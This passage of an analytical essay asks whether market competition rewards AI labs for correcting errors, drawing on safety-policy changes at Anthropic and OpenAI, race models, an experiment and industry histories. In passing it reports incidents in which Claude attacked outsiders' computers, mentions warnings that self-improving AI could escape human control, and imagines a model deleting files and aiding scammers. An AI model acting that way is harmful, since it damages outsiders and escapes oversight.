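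Whether the market rewards the practices is more doubtful, and some of the evidence that it doesn't comes from Amodei. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, listed nine actions by Anthropic that seemed at odds with its stated concern for safety. Amodei answered with nine decisions that had made AI safer at a commercial cost, including supporting SB 53, refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control and delaying the general release of its Mythos models. He also said that rivals sometimes promoted their own products by pointing to how strict Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons were. In the terms of the example above, these are at best 1% safeguards.

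Anthropic still stayed at the frontier, so the market did not eliminate a lab that made such choices. This does not show that the market rewards them, because a company with a very good product can afford some unprofitable caution, just as it can afford some waste.

### The November 2026 statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published an attack on this strategy. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says that the company has used "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that suits it.

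About 430 people had signed by the following evening, according to Frank (2026) in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*. Constantin (2026) notes in *Not a safe AI company* that the signatories rarely agree on anything else about AI. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart, as well as Max Tegmark, who campaigns against the dangers of AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build it as fast as possible. Such a broad list shows that distrust of Anthropic extends well beyond one camp. It doesn't show whether competition rewards careful labs, and the signatories may well disagree about that.

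Their accusation exposes a weak point in the race to the top. Customers, recruits and investors can't watch a lab test its models, so they judge it by reputation. A lab that relaxes its practices but keeps its reputation still gets the reward, without the effort. Selection would then favour labs that look careful, and rivals would learn to copy the appearance. The Center for AI Safety cites Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Calvin's list contains a similar charge, that Anthropic was the first company to supplement its main policy with a weaker compliance framework, which has no binding rules on how a lab uses models internally. Labs that imitate Anthropic can also copy its retreats.

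This can happen without bad faith. Thompson (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. People who are sure the world is safer with their company in the lead will tend to see whatever keeps it there as a safety measure.

Amodei's answer to Calvin, four weeks before the statement, addressed many of the same points, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two lists. Amodei treated the company's spending on chips and computing power, and its growing use of Claude to develop new models, as ordinary business, and defended the revised safety policy and the compliance framework on the grounds that they gave the company flexibility it needed. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have done better on a letter telling Congress that incidents in which Claude had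 attacked outsiders' computers were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, a leaked draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law, and a remark that "you can't do safety from second place".

The remark is a blunt version of Amodei's own condition that the careful lab must be at the frontier. Nate Soares, who signed the statement and runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacks the reasoning behind that condition. Writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares is unsure whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology because one would do it more safely than competitors, but argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary.

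Staying at the frontier also limits which errors a careful lab has time to correct. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a reading of the company's share-sale prospectus, suggests that Anthropic is willing to slow down only if the whole industry does. The company also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless its models take over the work of improving their successors. CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month when it would most want to stop and work on safety. That would be enough time to patch a model or repeat some tests, but probably not to replace the method used to train it.

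## The case that selection rewards speed and leaves some errors alone

The third view of selection is that competition leaves labs too little time to correct every error. Fixing an error that doesn't hurt a lab's competitive position would take engineers away from the next model, so the lab leaves it alone.

A lab might find that its model sometimes deletes customers' files and sometimes helps scammers write convincing letters asking pensioners for their bank details. The first fault could lose the lab its contracts, so engineers work on it all weekend. The victims of the second aren't customers and can't tell which model wrote the letter, so they put little commercial pressure on the lab to fix it. Competition would therefore seem to make labs correct their errors if one studied only the lab's support requests, but not if one studied pension fraud.

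### When fixing an error pays

Most errors cost their makers something, so what matters is whether they cost enough. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, consider a firm that can release an AI system now or test it first. If the system turns out to be unsafe, the firm pays for only part of the harm. That doesn't necessarily make the firm too hasty, because it also collects only part of the benefit. With no competitors, its interests match society's when two ratios are equal:

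harm that others bear ÷ harm that the firm pays for = benefit to consumers ÷ the firm's profit

An accident might do 100 of harm, of which the firm pays 20 and others bear 80, so the first ratio is 4. If the firm's profit is 10 and consumers gain 40, the second ratio is also 4, and the firm releases the system when society would want it to. If consumers gain only 10, the second ratio falls to 1 and the firm is too eager to release. The lab pays almost nothing for the harm from the fraudulent letters, so the first ratio is enormous, and no plausible benefit to its customers could make the second ratio as large.

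Buyers may also notice an error and still not get it fixed. Kumar (2025), in *Pricing AI Model Accuracy*, models two firms whose buyers care about different mistakes. In one example, two tools look for tumours in medical images. Tool A raises false alarms 20% of the time and misses 20% of tumours, while tool B raises false alarms 10% of the time and misses 30% of tumours. Some hospitals care mostly about false alarms and others mostly about missed tumours. With these error rates, the firms charge the same price and split the market evenly.

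If A's maker cuts its false alarms to 15%, the tools become more alike and the firms compete harder on price. By Kumar's formulas, A's market share rises to about 56%, but its price falls by 17% and its revenue by 7%. If the firm instead cuts missed tumours to 15%, where it is already ahead, its revenue rises by 42%. So a firm does better by extending its strength than by repairing its weakness, even when the repair is free. The result requires buyers who mind one error more to mind the other less, and it assumes that everybody knows both firms' error rates. Hospitals that disliked both errors equally would pay for any improvement. Still, the result shows that firms won't necessarily fix an error just because buyers notice it.

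### Two labs and a pause

A small example shows when a lab should pause for repairs. Two labs compete for a prize worth 100. If both race, each has a 50% chance of winning, but there is a 20% risk of an accident that destroys the prize. The risk falls to 10% if one lab pauses for repairs and to zero if both do. A lab's expected winnings are 100 times its chance of winning times the chance of no accident.

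Each lab's expected payoff is 0.50 × 100 × 0.80 = 40 if both race and 50 if both pause. If only one lab pauses, its payoff depends on how far it falls behind.

| Chance of winning after pausing alone | Lab's choice | If the rival races | If the rival pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Race | 40 | 58.5 |
| 35% | Pause | 31.5 | 50 |
| 48% | Race | 40 | 46.8 |
| 48% | Pause | 43.2 | 50 |

At 35%, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both labs race and expect 40, although each would expect 50 if both paused. An agreement to pause would not hold without enforcement, since a lab that broke it could expect 58.5. At 48%, pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither lab needs an agreement.

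The lab's better choice changes when 90 times its chance of winning equals 40, which happens at a chance of about 44%. The figure is the same if the rival pauses. A repair that removes half the danger is therefore worth making if it lowers the lab's chance of winning by less than about 5.6 points. If the repair lowered the risk by only 2 points, that limit would be about 1.2 points.

These results depend on the accident destroying the prize. If the accident harmed only outsiders, a lab with a 48% chance of winning after pausing alone would expect 48 from pausing and 50 from racing, so it would race. When a lab bears none of the harm from an error, any reduction in its chance of winning is enough to deter it from pausing alone.

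A race to the top requires customers, recruits and investors to prefer careful labs strongly enough to keep a lab above the threshold while it pauses. The two sides disagree about whether that preference is strong enough, which probably depends on how long the pause lasts.

### More firms and a prize not worth winning

Real labs choose how much to spend on safety, not just whether to pause. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which makes the firm more likely to build AGI first, and safety, which delays AGI but makes it less likely to cause a catastrophe. Such a catastrophe would harm everyone, including the firms that lost the race.

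Dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts a larger share to speed. Being careful only delays a firm without rivals, but a firm with nine rivals will probably lose the prize if it is careful. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, that "the more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes".

Once enough firms compete, they race for a prize with a negative expected value. Suppose that AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it without a catastrophe, and that every firm loses 200 in a catastrophe. With few firms and a 20% risk, the winner expects 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40. If more firms enter and the risk rises to 40%, the winner expects 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, so each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out and lets a rival build it expects −80, because it faces the same risk with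 no chance of the prize, so it keeps racing. With these numbers, the winner's expected value turns negative once competition pushes the risk above one third.

The same turning point determines whether more resources make the race safer. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes the race safer when there are few firms, presumably because they spend part of those resources protecting a prize worth having, but more dangerous when there are many. A tax on computing power could therefore make the race more dangerous in a concentrated industry.

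As UChicago Harris points out, the model could explain why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster and ask for regulation while spending billions on the race. They may sincerely prefer a slower race and still be unable to slow down alone. However, if a lab in the model can convince its rivals that it has committed to moving carefully, they should slow down too. This differs from the two-lab example, in which the rival's best choice never changed.

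Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a model of three labs to estimate how far rivals would slow down. It covers the period between the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs get through this period in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common speed limit, they take 69 months and the risk is about 4%. Delay helps because safety researchers keep learning, which reduces the danger still ahead by about 8% with each extra month, though each month also adds exposure to the models that already exist.

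If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. If every lab must use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, but the labs keep racing, the risk falls only from 75% to 54%. Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. It provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit, so the labs in the model race as fast as before.

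Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by another group, the AI Futures Project, and does not present them as forecasts. Two features of the model also limit what it can show about selection. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research on more capable models. The finding that the contest accounts for most of their haste therefore partly follows from that choice. The labs' payoffs also leave out what customers pay along the way, so buyers in the model cannot reward a careful lab.

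Competition can even make firms too slow. In Choi and colleagues' model, two firms may each wait for the other to release its system and reveal whether the technology is safe. This can happen when the systems are similar enough that each firm can learn what to expect from the other's accident, and when private testing reveals little. A lab that holds back a model may therefore be waiting for a rival to find the errors first.

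### An experiment on falling behind

These models all assume that firms calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. The 338 participants, recruited online, played in pairs as the heads of rival companies. In each round, a participant chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of the experiment's currency.

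The winner could then lose everything. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the treatment. In the 90% treatment, a participant who chose Unsafe in all nine rounds of a typical game against a rival who always chose Safe would win about 122 units but have only a 10% chance of keeping them, for an expected payoff of about 12. Always choosing Safe against the same rival would earn 59. Even so, participants in this treatment often chose Unsafe.

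Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their main predictions in advance, and the data supported none of them. They expected a higher maximum risk to make people more careful, but found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% treatments. They added the 10% treatment later. They also expected participants' attitudes to risk, which they measured separately, to predict their choices, but this prediction failed too.

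They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people were more likely to take a risk if their rival had just taken one. For a participant who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (p = 0.002 or 0.001, depending on the version of the analysis).

The effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both participants had just chosen Safe, each step ahead reduced a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe by 26% in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and by 21% in another (p = 0.113, not significant by the usual standard). For participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, however, the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again rose slightly with a lead. This experiment gives only modest support for the idea that falling behind encourages recklessness, though the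 idea may well be true.

The experiment also cannot show how much competition contributes, because every participant had a rival. Participants bore all the risk they took, so the experiment did not include errors that harm other people. It is only a guess, but if people match a rival's recklessness when their own winnings are at stake, they might do so more readily when somebody else would bear the loss.

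### The capability trap

Firms also neglect errors that will eventually hurt their own business. *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (2002), by the MIT management researchers Nelson Repenning and John Sterman, explains how this happens. Output depends on how many hours people spend producing things and on how well their tools and procedures work. Tools and procedures decline slowly without maintenance and take time to recover. Moving an hour from production to repair therefore lowers output today and raises it only later.

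Suppose a team at an AI lab works 40 hours a week and completes one task an hour. It spends no time fixing its faulty testing software, so its productivity falls by 5% a month. If it moved 16 hours a week to repairs, its productivity would rise by 5% a month instead, but its output would immediately drop from 40 tasks a week to 24. For six months, the team would complete fewer tasks each week than it would have without the repairs. It would not make up all the lost work until the twelfth month, when it would complete 41 tasks a week instead of 23.

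A manager who has to show results within two quarters would see only the loss. Cutting repair time, by contrast, looks like a success because output rises within days and the damage appears much later. Repenning and Sterman found that when output jumps under pressure, managers tend to conclude that the staff had been slacking, and they apply more pressure. The staff respond with shortcuts, which cause more faults and leave even less time for repairs.

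The trap would be hard for a frontier lab to avoid, since six months can cover several rounds of new models. Even a firm without close rivals can fall into it just by setting ambitious targets. Competition makes the trap worse by giving managers less time to wait for results. Over a longer period, competition could have the opposite effect, because a lab that got through the first six months would outproduce its rivals. So the trap supports the third view only if the race is short, or if investors and customers leave before the repairs produce results.

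### The race in the labs' own rules

One defence against the capability trap is for labs to decide on repairs before they are under pressure. They can do this in their safety frameworks, but two leading labs have since made their frameworks depend on what their rivals do.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). The conditions are that OpenAI first confirms that the risks have really changed, announces the adjustment publicly, checks that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its own safeguards at a more protective level. The reasoning seems to be that once a dangerous ability is freely available elsewhere, holding back a similar model protects few people.

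Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of a change in how OpenAI handles persuasion. The framework no longer covers the risk that OpenAI's models could manipulate people, and OpenAI relies instead on other policies, such as limits on political campaigning. This is close to a pure unpriced error, since the harm from political manipulation falls mostly on people who are not paying customers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, found its structure more sensible than the old one's, but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards do not state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. OpenAI still uses the framework. It called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks in May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), and in August it applied the framework to a forthcoming model's hacking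 abilities, as described in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

Anthropic's change went further. Its original 2023 policy, which PC Gamer quotes, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that requirement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

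Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons. Tests for dangerous abilities had proved ambiguous, so the company often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. The American government had become less interested in regulating AI. And some safeguards that the old policy might have required later, such as protection against the most capable state hackers, were probably beyond any single company.

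These documents show what labs believe about selection, not its actual effects. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it was not responding to losses from a pause. It also reported putting its existing safeguards in place at reasonable cost. The evidence would be stronger if a lab had paused, lost its position and then changed its rules. But labs that act on the belief will leave the same errors uncorrected even if it is false.

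Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, which closely match the two-lab example. It will delay if it has a clear lead, when a pause would only slightly reduce its chance of winning. It will also delay to match its competitors' safeguards if it has strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk of catastrophe. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, where pausing alone would most reduce its chance of winning.

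The second promise could still be valuable if other labs copied it. If, in the 35% case, each lab promised to pause as long as the other did, and each could check, then a lab that broke the agreement would start a race worth 40 rather than gain 58.5. Both labs would do better to keep pausing, which is worth 50. But checking is difficult, and Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information. Conditional rules can also spread carelessness. Under OpenAI's clause, one rival's reckless release could lead a lab to loosen safeguards it had no other reason to loosen.

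Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some of them now consider any lab's safety commitments worthless. He also asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

Anthropic has since revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* several times. In April 2026 it clarified that it might pause even when the policy did not require it to. In the July version, the company says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that its promises do not cover. That leaves the decision to the managers at the time, who are the people under pressure. They can still decide to stop. In November Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).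 The company has also promised a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

Anthropic's chief executive accepts much of the third view but thinks labs can counteract the pressure it describes. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and wants legislation to limit the speed of development. Amodei also describes a way to penalize labs for errors that customers never see. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

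This could work even for harms that fall entirely on outsiders, as long as skilled researchers care about them and can choose between employers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead other labs about how much recruits care about it. Mowshowitz also objects that a lab that stays at the frontier to set an example pushes its rivals to develop AI faster as well as more carefully.

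## Does changing an organization make it more likely to fail?

The three views of selection differ first on whether change in itself makes an organization more likely to fail. Hannan and Freeman argued that it does. If they were right, a lab that reorganizes to fix a mistake takes a risk that rivals avoid by not reorganizing, on top of the time and money it spends. Sociologists have tested the claim on newspapers, airlines, mortgage lenders and car makers. Some changes made firms more likely to fail, but many had no detectable effect.

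### Following every firm in an industry

Comparing the lifespans of firms that changed with those of firms that didn't would make change look safer than it is, because a firm has to survive for a while before it can change anything. For example, a car maker that closed after six months probably never redesigned its engines, so it would count as a short-lived firm that didn't change.

Researchers avoid this problem by dividing each firm's history into short periods. For each period they record the firm's age and size, any change it made, and whether it closed. They can then compare firms that were all open when the period began. *Shifting Gears, Shifting Niches* (Dobrev, Kim and Carroll, 2003) does this for 2,197 American car makers between 1885 and 1981. It covers 8,892 periods of up to a year, in which 2,051 firms disbanded or left the industry, or about 23 exits per 100 periods. It does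 not count mergers as failures, because a merger can be a sign of success.

In a typical model, each characteristic of a firm multiplies its failure rate:

failure rate = basic rate × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here x₁ might be 1 in a year when the firm changed and 0 in other years. An estimate of 0.5 for b₁ means that firms that changed failed at about 1.65 times the rate of similar firms that did not, and an estimate of zero means that the two rates were equal.

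Counting failures without dividing by the number of firms at risk can mislead. After the American government deregulated the airline industry in October 1978, many more airlines failed each year, but many more had also opened. Kelly and Amburgey found no increase in the failure rate.

### Disruption and its result

Dobrev and colleagues separate two ways a change can affect a firm's survival, using a framework that William Barnett and Glenn Carroll proposed in 1995. The process effect, which is what Hannan and Freeman warned about, is the disruption of moving from the old arrangement to the new one. The content effect depends on whether the new arrangement suits the market better or worse than the old one.

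Suppose a firm with a failure rate of 5% a year replaces its technology. The disruption adds 5 percentage points in the first year, and this added risk halves each year after that, while the better technology permanently removes 1 point. The firm's failure rate is 9% in the first year, 6.5% in the second, 5.25% in the third and about 4.6% in the fourth. From the fourth year on, the firm is safer each year than if it had never changed. But because of the extra risk in the first three years, its overall chance of survival takes about ten years to catch up with that of an identical firm that didn't change. If the new technology removed 2 points, it would catch up within five years.

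Two researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same change if one followed the firms for three years and the other for fifteen.

To isolate the process effect among car makers, Dobrev and colleagues controlled for the position each firm ended up in, which they described by the range of horsepower across all its models. They controlled for the width of that range, its distance from the range of the four largest producers, and the number of rivals whose ranges overlapped with it. They then added a variable for whether the midpoint of the range had moved since the previous year. They attribute any remaining effect of moving to disruption.

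### How long the danger lasts

Hannan and Freeman expected the danger of change to fade as new routines settled. Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett found this pattern in *Resetting The Clock* (1993), which followed 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years. A newspaper's failure rate rose immediately after a change and then declined. The effect also depended on how old the newspaper was when it changed.

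Two of the same researchers, Kelly and Amburgey, had earlier found no such effect among American airlines. They studied 136 airlines between 1962 and 1985, of which 62 failed. They looked at four changes: moving from carrying one product, such as passengers, to carrying several, moving from several to one, buying subsidiaries to enter new lines of business, and selling subsidiaries off. None had a significant effect on failure.

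These results may be compatible. Kelly and Amburgey counted all the changes an airline had made so far, so a change in 1965 still counted in 1980. If the danger lasted only two years, most of the years they counted would have been safe, and averaging over them could have hidden the danger. The sample was also small, with only 89 changes, ten of which were sales of subsidiaries. The estimated effect of these sales, b in the formula above, was 0.72 with a standard error of 0.56, which is consistent with no effect but also with a large increase in risk.

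Kelly and Amburgey acknowledge that they missed some of the main changes that followed deregulation, such as routes organized around hubs, complicated fares and frequent-flyer programmes. Until 1978, a federal board controlled entry, exit and prices, which may have protected some airlines from the consequences of a badly managed change. Kelly and Amburgey suggest another explanation, that airlines that changed repeatedly developed routines for making changes.

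Dobrev and colleagues found no sign that the added risk of failure for car makers faded with time since their last change. They note that several other studies had the same result, and suggest that this may be because some firms had moved to the wrong position. The disruption caused by a change should eventually end, but a firm selling a range of engines that few people want will keep losing customers. An AI lab that replaced a flawed training method with a worse one would have the same problem.

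### Which changes and which firms

Heather Haveman examined eight core changes by California savings and loan associations, which mainly lend money for homes. According to Kelly and Amburgey, three of the changes made an association more likely to fail and five had no significant effect. If none of the eight mattered, we would expect fewer than one significant result by chance, so the three are probably not all due to chance.

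Kelly and Amburgey found similarly mixed results among voluntary organizations. Those that changed their service area or sponsor were more likely to fail. Changing goals or structure made no significant difference, and organizations that replaced their chief executive became less likely to fail.

The effect also varied among firms that made the same change. Across all car makers, shifting the range of engines had no significant effect, though the estimated risk was slightly lower. But when Dobrev and colleagues allowed the effect to vary with size, they found a large increase in risk for mid-sized firms. The table uses their estimates to compare a firm that shifted its range with one of the same size that did not, assuming that each firm's engines were all about equally powerful.

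| Cars made in a year | Failure rate after a shift, relative to no shift |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 1.4 |
| 2,600 | 1.7 |
| 100,000 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0 |
| 5,000,000 | 0.8 |

A workshop that builds one car a year has few other routines for a change to disturb. A firm making 2,600 has suppliers, machines and dealers that must all adjust, but lacks the money that lets a very large firm absorb a bad year. Changing was less risky for firms with a varied range of products. At the average spread of 13 horsepower between products, the peak risk multiplier falls from 1.7 to about 1.5, and a spread of 67 horsepower cancels the added risk. Dobrev and colleagues think that firms with varied products were better at moving resources from one product to another.

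The study counts a shift in engines as a change to the core of the firm, but car makers made such shifts in 52% of the yearly periods, so they are hard to regard as rare upheavals. The measure probably combines a few real transformations with many small adjustments, which would make the transformations look less dangerous than they were.

### Firms that change because they are failing

The main weakness of all these studies is that firms choose when to change. A car maker that is running out of money may try a different engine as a last resort and then close anyway. Such cases would make change look more dangerous than it is, because the change didn't cause the closure.

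Dobrev and colleagues tried to correct for this in two stages. They first estimated how likely each firm was to shift its engines in a given year, based on its size, age, position and history. They then added a term based on these estimates to the model of failure. If firms that were likely to change were also likely to fail for other reasons, the new term should account for the difference and the apparent effect of changing should shrink. The effect did not shrink, and the estimate of how strongly the danger grew with size rose slightly, from 0.22 to 0.26.

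Two other results from the original model were no longer significant. One was that each earlier shift reduced a car maker's failure rate by about 3%, as if firms learned from experience. The other was that the danger fell again for the largest firms.

The correction also uses nearly the same information as the original model, and none of it measures profits or cash. A firm could be close to bankruptcy before its output or engines showed signs of trouble. So the correction makes reverse causation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

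The bias can also make change look safer than it is, because healthy firms can afford to expand and were already less likely to fail. In one version of Kelly and Amburgey's analysis, larger airlines were both more likely to enter new lines of business and less likely to fail. Kelly and Amburgey controlled for size but left financial performance and spare resources for future work.

The data also omit changes that a firm attempted and gave up. In 1938 Ford tried to reach new customers with a smaller car. After several years of development, the car was 600 pounds lighter than the regular Ford but only $36 cheaper to build, and Ford dropped the project. If Ford's other engines stayed the same, the data would show no change in those years. A lab that spends a year on a new training method and then returns to the old one would look equally stable from outside.

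Changes that firms did not choose would provide a better test. For example, if a law required labs above a certain size to give their testers a veto, researchers could compare labs just above the threshold with labs just below it. But there are so few frontier labs that even this comparison might be inconclusive.

### Which corrections at AI labs resemble these changes

These researchers recorded changes made for any reason and did not set out to study how mistakes are corrected. The table matches some corrections with the most similar changes they recorded.

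| Correction at a lab | Core feature affected | Closest change studied | Effect on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a system prompt | None | Mergers between similar airlines | Not significant |
| Stopping a training run under an existing rule | None | None | Unknown |
| Replacing the training method | Basic technology | Car makers' shifts in engine range | 0.7 to 1.7 times the usual rate, depending on size |
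| Giving safety staff a veto over launches | Authority structure | New structures at voluntary organizations | Not significant |
| Ending a training programme and leaving its market | Marketing strategy, perhaps basic technology | Airlines carrying fewer products; voluntary organizations changing service area | Not significant for airlines; higher for voluntary organizations |

An edit to a system prompt and an airline merger have little in common, but both leave the core unchanged. These studies don't suggest that such changes are dangerous, so they give a lab no reason to avoid patching a model.

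Halting a single training run under an existing rule leaves an organization's core unchanged, but ending a whole programme can alter it. If a lab decides it can't make autonomous agents safe and stops training them, it may have to find new work for several teams, cancel contracts and choose other customers. Managers might call either decision a pause, but only ending the programme resembles the changes that sociologists have studied.

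There is less evidence about shifts of power. Kelly and Amburgey studied only changes in strategy and said that researchers still needed to study changes in goals, authority and technology. Researchers also disagree about which features of an organization are core. Kelly and Amburgey describe structure as a core feature of voluntary organizations, while Singh and Lumsden list it as peripheral in their account of a related study. Dobrev treated replacing a newspaper's editor-in-chief as a core change, although other researchers had classed replacing a chief executive as peripheral.

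The cascade model avoids this dispute by classifying a change as core or peripheral according to how many further changes it sets off. Giving safety staff a veto is a peripheral change if they never use it, because almost nobody has to adjust, but a core change if they use it on every second launch, because the sales and training teams have to plan around it.

### How far the results apply to young labs

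The car data suggest that even firms only a few years old have some stability to lose, which weakens one reason to doubt that the results apply to AI labs. Dobrev and colleagues estimate that firms in their second or third year failed at about two thirds the rate of firms in their first six months, given the same size and similar conditions. A change that returned such a firm to a newcomer's risk would therefore have multiplied its failure rate by about 1.5, or by about 1.7 if the firm was between three and seven years old. Some of this decline with age may only reflect weak firms closing early, as noted above. Kelly and Amburgey found no evidence that young airlines were more likely to fail than old ones.

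Age may also affect which corrections a lab attempts. Singh and Lumsden describe a study of voluntary organizations in which all kinds of change seemed to become more frequent with age. After the researchers controlled for the time since the previous change, core changes became less frequent with age and peripheral ones more frequent. Other studies gave mixed results. If labs follow the same pattern as the voluntary organizations, core changes such as giving testers a veto will be easiest while a lab is young, and older labs will rely more on peripheral changes such as patches.

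A lab's past changes may also affect which changes it makes next. Airlines, newspapers and car makers all tended to repeat the kinds of change they had made before. Dobrev and colleagues estimated that a car maker that had shifted its engines 17 times was about twice as likely to do so again as one that never had, and more than four times as likely when the leading firms' position in the market was stable. Some firms may have been more prone to change from the start. But if making a change does make a firm more likely to repeat it, a lab that has once delayed a model for repairs, or loosened its safety rules, may be more likely to do so again.

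The speed of the AI industry could make change either more or less dangerous. A lab that reorganizes in two months is disrupted for less time than a car maker that needed two years. But it misses more opportunities in each of those months, as in the cascade model. Annual data on car makers can't show which effect is stronger.

Even the largest increase in these studies might not put a frontier lab at serious risk of closing. If a lab had a 2% chance of closing in a given year, multiplying that by 1.7 would raise it to 3.4%. The car makers started from a much higher rate, so the same multiplier meant many more closures. A lab is more likely to lose business than to close, and Dobrev and colleagues cite other research in which core changes hurt firms' performance at least temporarily.

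## Have error-correcting firms displaced entrenched ones in other industries?

Studies of failure rates don't separate error correction from other kinds of change, so they can't show whether firms that correct their errors take business from firms that don't. Bloom and Van Reenen (2007) provide slightly more direct evidence in *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*. They scored the management of 732 medium-sized firms in the United States, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Firms with better scores were more productive and more likely to survive, and bad management was more common where competition was weak.

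This fits the idea that competition removes firms that ignore their faults. But good management covers much more than error correction, and the survey also found many extremely badly managed firms still in business. The histories of particular industries help explain how such firms last.

### Toyota and General Motors

Every station on a Toyota assembly line has a cord. A worker who spots a defect pulls it to call for help, and pulls it again to stop the whole line if the problem needs more time. Stopping the line for a popular model can cost $10,000 a minute in lost profit, according to *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors* (Helper and Henderson, 2014). Toyota loses that money immediately and benefits later from fewer repairs and fewer lost customers.

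At General Motors in the 1960s and 1970s, a worker might screw in the same few bolts every 60 seconds and have no other responsibility. A separate department inspected the cars as they came off the line. If an inspector found a fault that had started an hour earlier, about sixty more cars might already have it.

In 1986 researchers at MIT compared a GM plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, with Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan. After adjustments to make the work comparable, GM took 31 hours to assemble a car and Toyota took 16. GM's plant had 130 assembly defects per 100 cars, compared with 45 at Toyota's. So Toyota's willingness to stop the line did not make it slower overall.

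GM had an unusually good chance to learn from Toyota. In 1984 the two companies formed NUMMI, a joint venture in a California factory that GM had closed two years earlier. The factory had been one of GM's least productive, and unexcused absences had often exceeded 20%. Almost all of NUMMI's assembly workers came from the old plant. Under Toyota's methods, they reached about the same productivity and quality as Toyota's workers in Japan.

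Yet GM took more than two decades to adopt those methods consistently, although it had plenty of money. Between 1980 and 1985 it spent over $45 billion on acquisitions and automation, more than Toyota and Honda together were then worth. Its managers at first attributed Toyota's advantage to cheap Japanese labour, and later to equipment. One vice-president ordered a manager to have every square inch of NUMMI photographed and to make a GM plant look the same. Some GM factories installed the cord, but workers who pulled it were shouted at.

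Helper and Henderson argue that the cord depends on a relational contract, an understanding that nobody can fully write down or enforce in court, and that both sides keep because they expect to go on dealing with each other. Suppose, for example, that stopping the line costs $20,000, while a real fault would reach sixty cars and cost $500 to repair in each, or $30,000 in total. Stopping then pays only if workers are right more than two thirds of the time. So managers have to trust the workers' judgement, and workers have to trust that nobody will punish them for an honest mistake.

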